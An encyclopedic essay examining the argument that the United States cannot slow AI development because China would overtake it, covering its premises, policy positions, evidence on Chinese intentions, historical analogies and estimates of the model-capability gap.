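# The race with China as an argument against slowing AI, and whether superintelligence is a prize worth winning

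## What is the argument that the United States cannot slow AI down alone?

The race argument is that a country must not slow its development of artificial intelligence (AI) alone, because a rival would reach superintelligence first and dominate that country. In current politics, the country is the United States and the rival is China. American officials and AI executives use the argument against proposals to pause AI development, and often against proposals to regulate it. It is an argument against unilateral restraint, which means slowing, pausing or limiting development without a matching commitment from the rival.

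Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive task. Forecasts of when either will arrive vary widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

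Developers build AI systems from data and compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. For at least a decade, more data and compute have produced steadily better models. Coding agents already do a large part of the engineering involved in building AI. If AI took over most of the research as well, each generation could produce a better successor sooner than the last did, and progress could accelerate into what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Much of the urgency of the race argument comes from this possibility, because a lead of a few months might then widen instead of closing. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas take time to pass through procurement and production.

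The alignment problem is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, even in situations they did not foresee and when the system is too capable for people to check its work. It remains unsolved for superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 9 September 2026 that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post that RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduced. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Short of that, failed alignment could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

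### The six premises

Politicians usually give the race argument in a sentence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave it at length in June 2024, in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, which did much to spread it. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. China will continue towards superintelligence whatever the United States does.
2. An American slowdown would cost the United States its lead.
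3. The first country with superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival, nuclear powers included.
4. The winner controls the system it has built.
5. A Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one.
6. Nobody could check whether the parties to an agreement to slow down were keeping it.

The first five premises are enough to conclude that the United States must not slow down alone. Only the sixth rules out slowing down together with China. Politicians tend to go from "not alone" to "not at all" without asking whether anyone could check an agreement.

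In 2025 Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly divided the argument into four claims: that AI could give a superpower world domination, that American domination would be good, that the United States could achieve it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing would remain the best option after other countries had reacted. Mateusz found that people argue about the last claim and take the others for granted.

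Other countries' reactions matter for the first premise too. If China would slow down once the United States did, the United States would lose no ground by slowing down, and the argument would support only watching China closely and staying ready to resume. But "whatever the United States does" also includes speeding up, which could make China speed up too. Mateusz draws a comparison with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, saying that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki led the Soviet Union to build its own arsenal.

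Whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down depends on the size of the lead and the length of the slowdown. A country that is a year ahead can lose six months and still be ahead, and a follower that learns by copying the leader may slow down when the leader does. For reasons like these, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, concludes that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. Someone who accepts this can still insist that the United States must not slow down by more than its lead, but that condition limits the length of a slowdown and would still allow a short one.

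If AI doesn't give the leading country a decisive advantage, it is like other important technologies. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks who won the races for electricity, cars and computers. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich, but Toyota and Tesla came along later, and every developed country now has cars. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks that, outside the most extreme scenarios, AI is more like the stealth bomber, in that a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can catch up.

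Much of the case for competing still holds. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch distinguish a definite race, which has a finish line and an irreversible result, from an indefinite one, such as the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, in which each side must avoid falling behind at any point but can reverse a loss later. They consider AI an indefinite race and still want the United States to stay in front, because Chinese leaders who saw a temporary lead slipping away might move against Taiwan while they could. This is a serious reason to keep up but a much weaker reason to accept a risk of human extinction, and Prasad and Welch make an exception for the case in which existential safety concerns become overwhelming.

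Politicians say least about the premise that the winner will control the system. If that premise is false, an American win would still end in disaster. An American slowdown alone would not be enough, since an uncontrollable Chinese system would be just as dangerous to Americans. But neither country would have a reason to hurry, and each government would have the same reason to want the other to stop. Whether developers can control the system may also depend on how much time they have. If they could achieve control with another year of work, racing would make a country more likely to finish first but less likely to control what it builds.

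Alexander points out that it is hard to have a decisive advantage and control at once. A lead of a few months is decisive only if AI improves itself extremely fast past some threshold, and in that case developers cannot test the system at one level before it reaches a far higher one. Slower progress gives them time to find and fix faults, but it also gives the rival time to catch up. He criticizes people who dismiss alignment because they consider AI an ordinary technology, then refuse any delay because they consider it a race. That criticism does not apply to Aschenbrenner, who expects an intelligence explosion fast enough to decide the balance of power but slow enough for the leader to stop partway through, for perhaps six months, to make sure its systems are safe. His version of the argument depends on whether there would be time for such a stop, which is an empirical question.

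If an American and a Chinese victory would be about equally good or bad, an impartial observer has no reason to run extra risks for the American one. Americans might still prefer dominating to submitting, but Chinese people could have the same preference. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, has said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and gave this as the reason for China's own push, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Third countries have no reason to take the American side of the argument unless an American victory would be morally better than a Chinese one.

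If each side could check that the other had slowed down, the United States would still have reason not to slow down alone. But the same premises would then make quite a strong case for negotiating with China, since both countries would have so much to fear from losing.

### Three versions and who holds them

People who accept most of these premises still disagree about what to do. Some want to race at full speed. Others want to stay ahead but use part of the lead to work on safety, and others would slow down only under a mutual agreement.

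The full-speed version grew out of older warnings about industrial competition. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Such remarks left unclear whether market share or world power was at stake, and Mateusz dates the rise of the stronger claim to 2024. That year, according to Rendall and colleagues, a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the Commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended anything similar. The Commission's 2026 report came out on 18 November with 30 recommendations, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Its discussion of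 AI focused on chips. The Commission found that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced processors and that the gap in compute remained significant, chiefly because of American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

By 2026 the argument had reached the top of the American government. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that on 8 September he told an audience in Washington, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and added that America's defence budget would not protect the country. He also stated the argument's first premise: "We can't pause on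 AI. China won't pause."

Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Republican leaders responded within a day. On CNN on 13 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). President Donald Trump told reporters in Ireland the same day that "whoever wins with AI wins". He worried about giving up America's edge and thought that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*). On 14 September he repeated the slogan on his network, Truth Social, and wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

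Johnson returned to the subject on 28 September, saying the United States needed neither a moratorium nor heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China". But in a Reuters/Ipsos survey that month, 55 percent of Americans supported slowing AI development, and respondents put safe development well ahead of global competitiveness, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*.

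Bessent told the news site Axios around the beginning of October that the United States could not let the Chinese overtake it. He also said that AI executives who call for a slowdown should slow down themselves, as El Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي* reports. The combination is odd because, if slower American laboratories would let China overtake the United States, it should make no difference whether Congress or the companies chose the slower pace. Bessent may have doubted that the companies really wanted to slow down.

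Talks with China have not changed the American position on speed. In November Bessent described a dialogue between the two governments on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. They would share practices for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents, but would not commit to slowing development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", granted that it had some bad elements that needed careful management, and said, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation".

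Anthropic is the best-known defender of the stay-ahead version. Its policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months with tighter export controls and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It wants that lead partly for safety. It argues that in a close race, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when the American lead is large. Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit from several of the measures it recommends, which is a reason to check its figures but does not make its reasoning wrong.

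Anthropic also differs from the White House in finding the word "race" misleading, because there may be no finish line after which one side has conclusively won. It expects a continuing contest over military power, markets and the rules that govern AI. The paper's case therefore depends less on a single decisive moment than Aschenbrenner's does, and Trump's slogan describes it poorly.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to build the lead and to use it. Aschenbrenner writes that a country could "cash in" part of its lead by delaying at a critical moment or by moving a large share of compute from making models stronger to aligning them. He thinks a country with a two-year lead could do this, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin at all. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as their lead allows.

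Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, spoke to people in Washington who wanted more export controls first and a slower pace afterwards. She asked them how large a lead the country would need before it gave up any of it to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, from December 2026, she reports that none of them had a clear answer and that the policies on offer suggested a larger lead is always better. This is a real weakness in the stay-ahead version of the argument. If no lead is ever large enough to justify slowing down, that version recommends the same conduct as racing at full speed, and its concern for safety has no practical effect. Its defenders could fix this by naming a figure in advance, such as Aschenbrenner's illustration of six months of delay out of a lead of perhaps two years.

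The third version is that the United States should slow down only under a mutual agreement, because slowing down alone is dangerous but checking compliance is possible. Amodei holds this view about any slowdown that would use up the American lead. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks an agreement would need either strong verification or a scope so limited that a country that broke it would gain no existential military advantage. He thinks a ban on certain dangerous uses of AI would be much easier to agree on than a broad limit on the speed of development, where the incentive to cheat could be enormous. Aschenbrenner calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to sign one would also understand what they stood to gain by breaking it.

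### How much worse would a Chinese victory be?

Members of Congress often state the moral premise as a contest between good and evil. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks describing an American "superhero" against a Chinese "supervillain". The more serious argument is that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Every dictatorship so far has depended on people to watch, arrest and shoot other people, and those people could refuse, defect or stage a coup. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would end this dependence. A ruler with robotic police and soldiers who always obeyed, and AI systems that checked every citizen for signs of dissent, might never lose power. Anthropic makes the same point about human enforcers and cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already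 combine facial recognition, biometric records and surveillance of communications on a scale that human officers alone could not manage.

Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still find out through competition, experiment and the correction of mistakes. He argues that a Communist Party with superintelligence could make its own view of the truth permanent. This is the most persuasive form of the premise because it does not assume that American values are better, so a reader can accept it without any special fondness for the United States.

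It does, however, count against every permanent winner. A decisive American advantage would also give a few people the means to crush opposition. Aschenbrenner admits that the temptation would be terrible, but he puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition. Mateusz is less confident, and warns that a race could concentrate power in the US government and its allied companies and erode the democracy it was meant to protect. The premise holds only if American institutions would still restrain a government that no longer needed soldiers, taxpayers or allies. They have a far better record of restraint than China's, but no institution has yet had to restrain a government like that.

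Scott Alexander doubts that it would matter much who won if the transition went well, meaning that somebody built superintelligence, it stayed aligned, and thousands of years of technical progress arrived within a few. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps for fear of a revolt against Chinese rule, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled superintelligence. There would also be so much wealth that fighting over how to divide it would be pointless. As long as the winner was "not actively a sadist", people could enjoy the results. Alexander concedes that his argument depends heavily on this condition, but he believes that Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet it. He concludes that the difference between Chinese and American rule after such a transition is too small to justify lowering humanity's chance of surviving it.

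This account of why rulers repress is weak because they can act from doctrine as well as fear of revolt. A ruler who doesn't enjoy cruelty could still decide permanently which religions everyone may practise or who may have children. Alexander expects disputes about reproduction to outlast the transition, and he is content to let China's National People's Congress settle them. Someone who cares about the ability to correct mistakes has good reason not to accept that arrangement.

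His argument also needs extreme abundance. If AI could automate the police but not end scarcity, rulers would still have rivals to fear and goods to ration, and the worry about lasting repression would be strongest. But the Chinese government could reach that point without winning any race, because models somewhat behind the best American ones could run a surveillance state. An American victory would free nobody in China unless the United States used its advantage to force a change of regime. An American lead could mostly prevent harm outside China: attacks on other countries' networks, military coercion, and the sale of surveillance systems to other autocrats, which Anthropic says has already helped some of them stifle dissent. These harms are serious, but smaller than a permanent dictatorship over the whole world, which would also require the decisive advantage.

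Even that prospect leaves open how much risk to take to avoid it. Aschenbrenner wants to preserve humanity's ability to notice and undo its mistakes, and losing control of AI would destroy that ability for Americans and Chinese alike.

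## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

The word "race" covers three different contests between the United States and China. In the first, companies compete for customers, investors and engineers. The second is to put AI to work throughout the economy and the armed forces. The third is a sprint to superintelligence directed and funded by a government, as the American atomic bomb project was. Bessent's warning that there would be no day after tomorrow makes most sense for the third, but much of the usual evidence for a Chinese race concerns the other two. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* makes a similar distinction, comparing the economic contest to a race for oil rather than to the building of nuclear weapons.

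Each contest produces different evidence. Product launches, price cuts and fundraising show commercial competition. Adoption targets, military procurement and subsidies for factories that install AI show competition to adopt the technology. For a state sprint to superintelligence, the government would have to gather very large numbers of chips in a few places. Its leaders would tell officials that superintelligence was the goal, and they would probably stop companies from publishing their best models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that an intelligence service could look for such signs by estimating the electricity that Chinese data centres use, tracking smuggled chips, and keeping lists of the most important organisations and researchers.

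### What the Chinese government has planned and paid for

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing a race date from that plan. But the government was mostly interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving vehicles and industrial automation at the time, according to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer in a Chinese sprint and a sceptic. The state's AI "megaproject" of those years divided about $300 million among dozens of small research projects.

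The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, first mentioned AGI in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. An article in the party newspaper People's Daily soon explained it in that sense, as AI that can do many tasks. The industry ministry then offered money for "AGI" in the same funding round as the metaverse and humanoid robots. Its projects aimed at data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

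Later plans are similar. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out. The strategy aims to use AI across industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this cautious wording doesn't suggest a national emergency. China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

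All this is good evidence that China is in the second contest, and China may be winning it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that China is spreading AI through society faster than the United States is. The military side is harder to assess. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to the military. But the military has sought Nvidia's best processors, which suggests that it is interested in AI.

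There is much less evidence of a state sprint. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they saw no sign of a major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project. They say most of the government's influential advisers consider current AI methods a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Nor does China's use of its chips look like a sprint. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites an estimate that the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. The chips went to many small sites instead, and many stood underused. American export controls cannot explain this scattering, though they can explain why China has too few chips.

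Chinese companies also let anyone download many of their best models, and the Chinese government encourages this. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would have good reason to forbid it. But open models help a country that is behind win goodwill and attract foreign developers to build on its work, so Beijing could favour them now and close them later. There are a few signs of greater caution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Even so, Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

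China has also made proposals for governing AI internationally. In February 2025, with government support, Chinese experts launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and offered a framework for cooperation on AI risks. At the World AI Conference that year, Premier Li Qiang announced a governance plan that called for global technical standards and safe, controllable AI. Emmie Hine, a researcher at Yale, notes in *AI's Great Power Paradox* that the plan leaves Washington to take part or look obstructionist, and she doubts that the Trump administration will agree to serious talks. Beijing could therefore gain from the offer without ever having to honour it, which weakens such proposals as evidence that China wants to cooperate. Triolo, who favours cooperation, reports that no leading Chinese AI company attended an important safety meeting in Singapore in 2025, and that the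 Chinese government's position remained unclear.

### How the idea of a race arose

In "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He does not deny that the two countries compete. If the Chinese government is not sprinting, his conclusion may explain why so many Americans believe that it is.

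"When the chips are down", a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim finished in April 2026, examines who promoted the story and what they wanted. One of the four wrote the Transformer article, which draws on this research. The paper traces the argument through advertisements, congressional testimony and lobbying documents, and compares these with the contracts, investments and government posts of the people who used it. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would help Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz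 claimed that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mention China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

The American goal in the race has also changed. Several of Joe Biden's officials believed that AGI would come soon and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips. Under Donald Trump, Sriram Krishnan, an adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a "distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said winning the race meant that the world ran on American technology. That goal was a reason to sell chips abroad. Rendall and colleagues take the later loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either.

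Triolo traces the race to people who worried about AI safety. Some of them thought chips were the easiest way to control dangerous AI, whoever developed it. He writes that attention narrowed from misuse in general to China around 2021 and 2022, and the American export controls of October 2022 followed. He recalls that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo and Ó hÉigeartaigh fear a self-fulfilling prophecy in which American controls give Beijing a reason to finance its own chips, and Americans can then cite those chips as proof of a race.

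This research convincingly shows who spread the claim and who profited from it, but lobbyists with something to sell can still be right about China. The Transformer article has to judge Chinese intentions from published plans and from specialists such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who says the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its goals over the next five years. These are reasonable sources, but they would not reveal a secret decision. Transformer also has a connection to the story, which the article discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), financed some of the organisations that shaped Biden's policy.

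### The case that a sprint is coming

Chinese AI executives, like their American counterparts, often say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. In early 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, named AGI as the company's ultimate goal. Alibaba committed more than 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) to computing infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on all capital projects in the previous decade.

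By September 2026 Wu was talking about superintelligence. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) reports his plan for a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Alibaba's flagship model has 2.4 trillion and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). Wu said that Alibaba's researchers had made "meaningful" progress on models that find their own weaknesses, run experiments and produce training data with little human help. Such self-improvement is an early form of the process that could lead to an intelligence explosion. He also presented a new chip that Alibaba can link in clusters of up to 500,000, and set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032.

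These plans address part of the sceptic's case from 2025, when nobody in China was building clusters on the American scale. But they are still plans, and Alibaba will not mass-produce the chip until early 2027. Wu was also speaking to investors, and the company's shares rose 5 percent that day. Anyone who discounts Altman's warnings about China because OpenAI wants public money has similar reason to discount Wu's promises. The original commitment averages about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon spent $77.8 billion on capital projects in 2024. Still, Alibaba is at least a large company that says it is trying to build superintelligence and is investing toward that goal.

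State funding is harder to interpret. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for the AI industry over five years, at an event that every major ministry attended. Its chairman called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". The third round of China's national chip fund added $47 billion. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that the bank's money is also for robotics, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, that state banks avoid speculative research, and that a government could want its own chips for economic or military reasons without believing in AGI. These points are fair, but chips and data centres bought for ordinary purposes would be just as useful if China later decided to race.

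China could also be pursuing AGI in a way that American observers overlook. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) find that China's top state-funded AI institutes are exploring alternatives to large language models, including AI that learns through a body. Zhu Songchun, who leads one of these institutes in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will ever be enough to reach AGI. China could therefore be ambitious about AGI despite its shortage of giant clusters, but its state-funded researchers do not all seem to be relying on the method that most Americans expect to produce superintelligence soon.

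A country that is behind in AI would benefit if the leader slowed down, so it has every reason to praise caution whatever it intends. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang has promised that China will not "engage in unrestrained international competition", and ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomacy. The objection is sound, so actions that require a sacrifice should count for more than speeches. In 2023, Baidu had to keep its chatbot from the general public for months while the government wrote rules and granted a licence. Beijing was willing to let a leading company lose time to keep control over what the public could use. But a government could be strict about releasing chatbots while privately hurrying the training of stronger models.

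ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won the debate, and named two developments that would change that verdict: a radical concentration of resources by the government or major investors, and a change of tone in public statements. By autumn 2026 Alibaba had gone some way towards both, but the central government's published plans had not. The most likely interpretation is that Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence as a commercial goal, and that the state supports them as part of a much broader industrial policy.

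That is still enough to support a weak form of the race argument's first premise. Alibaba would not stop just because OpenAI did. But the evidence does not support the claim that China will sprint whatever the United States does. The Politburo took up AGI only after ChatGPT, and Beijing could react the same way to an American crash programme. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese government to recognise the importance of AGI sooner or later in any case. If he is right, the absence of a sprint today only delays competition from China, perhaps by a few years.

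### How the slowdown debate looked from Beijing

Amodei called for slower AI progress in September 2026, and Johnson and Bessent rejected a moratorium. The Global Times, a state newspaper that belongs to People's Daily, argued that the two sides agreed. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who say that both want to contain China and preserve American hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. He predicted that no company would slow down.

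Amodei's proposal made this reading easy because it also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against distillation by Chinese companies. Qi cites both demands. To explain American anxiety, she also quotes a JPMorgan analysis that found open models such as Kimi K3 had come close to the leading American models and were much cheaper to run. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the debate by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and calling for joint development of AI.

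An article in a party newspaper is evidence of what the authorities want people to hear, which may differ from what they believe. The other two experts Qi quotes work at trade institutes, and none of the three is identified as a specialist in AI safety. Chinese scientists who fear loss of control might have answered differently. But the article shows that an American slowdown would earn little trust by itself. If Washington slowed its own companies and tightened chip controls at the same time, Chinese officials could easily see the controls as the purpose of the slowdown. American talk of dominance has a similar effect. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the first line of Trump's AI plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

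### Three earlier fears

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated rival programmes before. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which he later regretted, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission months earlier. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war and kept only a modest research programme. Allied investigators learned this from captured papers late in 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project, but it continued, and the United States used its bombs against Japan, which had no comparable programme.

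The American atomic bomb project shows that a country can start racing a rival that has already stopped, and can continue after its original reason for racing is gone. It cannot show that China's effort is small. The two situations also differ, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models, whereas the Allies knew little about German physics. And the project doesn't show that the Americans were wrong to start, given what they knew in 1939 and who governed Germany.

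After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American analysts predicted that it would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead, and an intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25. Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting about missiles he did not have, and the American air force and its suppliers had an interest in believing him. Rendall and colleagues compare today's technology lobby more generally to past groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from competitive policies and exaggerated foreign threats. The resemblance is a reason to check the lobby's claims independently, but the claims could still be true. The Soviet Union did catch up in intercontinental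 missiles by about 1970.

Suspicion of the Soviet Union was justified in the case of biological weapons. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969, and both countries signed the treaty banning them in 1972. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. This case is a reason for caution about relying on China's published plans and diplomatic proposals, because the Soviet Union broke even a binding treaty.

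Even so, the secret germ-weapons programme did not let the Soviet Union dominate the United States, which had given up its germ weapons but kept its nuclear ones. A sprint to superintelligence would also be harder to hide than a weapons programme in a pharmaceutical factory, because of the chips and electricity it would need. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before he emigrated, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped developing germ weapons.

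## Would China take the lead if American developers slowed down?

Chinese companies would probably keep building stronger models if American companies slowed down. Whether they would take the lead depends on how far behind they are now and how much of their speed comes from having American models to follow. Researchers can measure the gap fairly well but can only roughly estimate how much the American models help.

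### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates give the gap between Chinese and American models in months. Researchers find the first American model that scored about as well as the best Chinese model, then count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk. In autumn 2026, Epoch put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

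Government testers disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones, even when they test the same model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American agency, found DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly eight months behind and the gap widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the gap shrinking. It put V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with its estimate of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. DeepSeek acknowledges a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

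The choice of tests explains some of this. CAISI tested V4 Pro in five fields and found it almost level with the best American models in mathematics but well behind in abstract reasoning and software development. The model also did worse on CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's paper had suggested. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points out that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly constant gap.

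Other studies compare scores instead of dates, which makes the gap look much smaller. According to Stanford's 2025 AI Index, the best American model beat the best Chinese one by 9.26 percent on chatbot tests in January 2024 and by only 1.7 percent about a year later. Xataka's *Estados Unidos ha perdido casi toda su ventaja en IA* took this to mean that the United States had lost almost all its advantage. But a percentage cannot be converted into months. If a test is easy enough that both models do well, they will score about the same even when one is half a year behind the other.

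Release dates probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which would make the lead about nine months, but the adjustment is a personal estimate that nobody outside the companies can check.

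All these figures measure how long ago American developers were where Chinese developers are now, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. For a decision about slowing down, it matters more how long Chinese developers would need to reach today's American level, which can only be forecast. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic built earlier in 2026, was the first model to raise serious national security concerns. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a co-founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai) promised a Chinese model that matched it by the end of the year, while the American think tank IAPS expected one in February 2027. Both forecasts assume that China can keep learning from American models as it does now.

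### What a lead in computing power is worth

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how far Chinese companies would trail American ones if they had only compute to rely on. According to ChinaTalk's account of the reasoning, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures.

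The relation behind these numbers is logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ (American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This comparison follows from the same relation, since a fourfold increase is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

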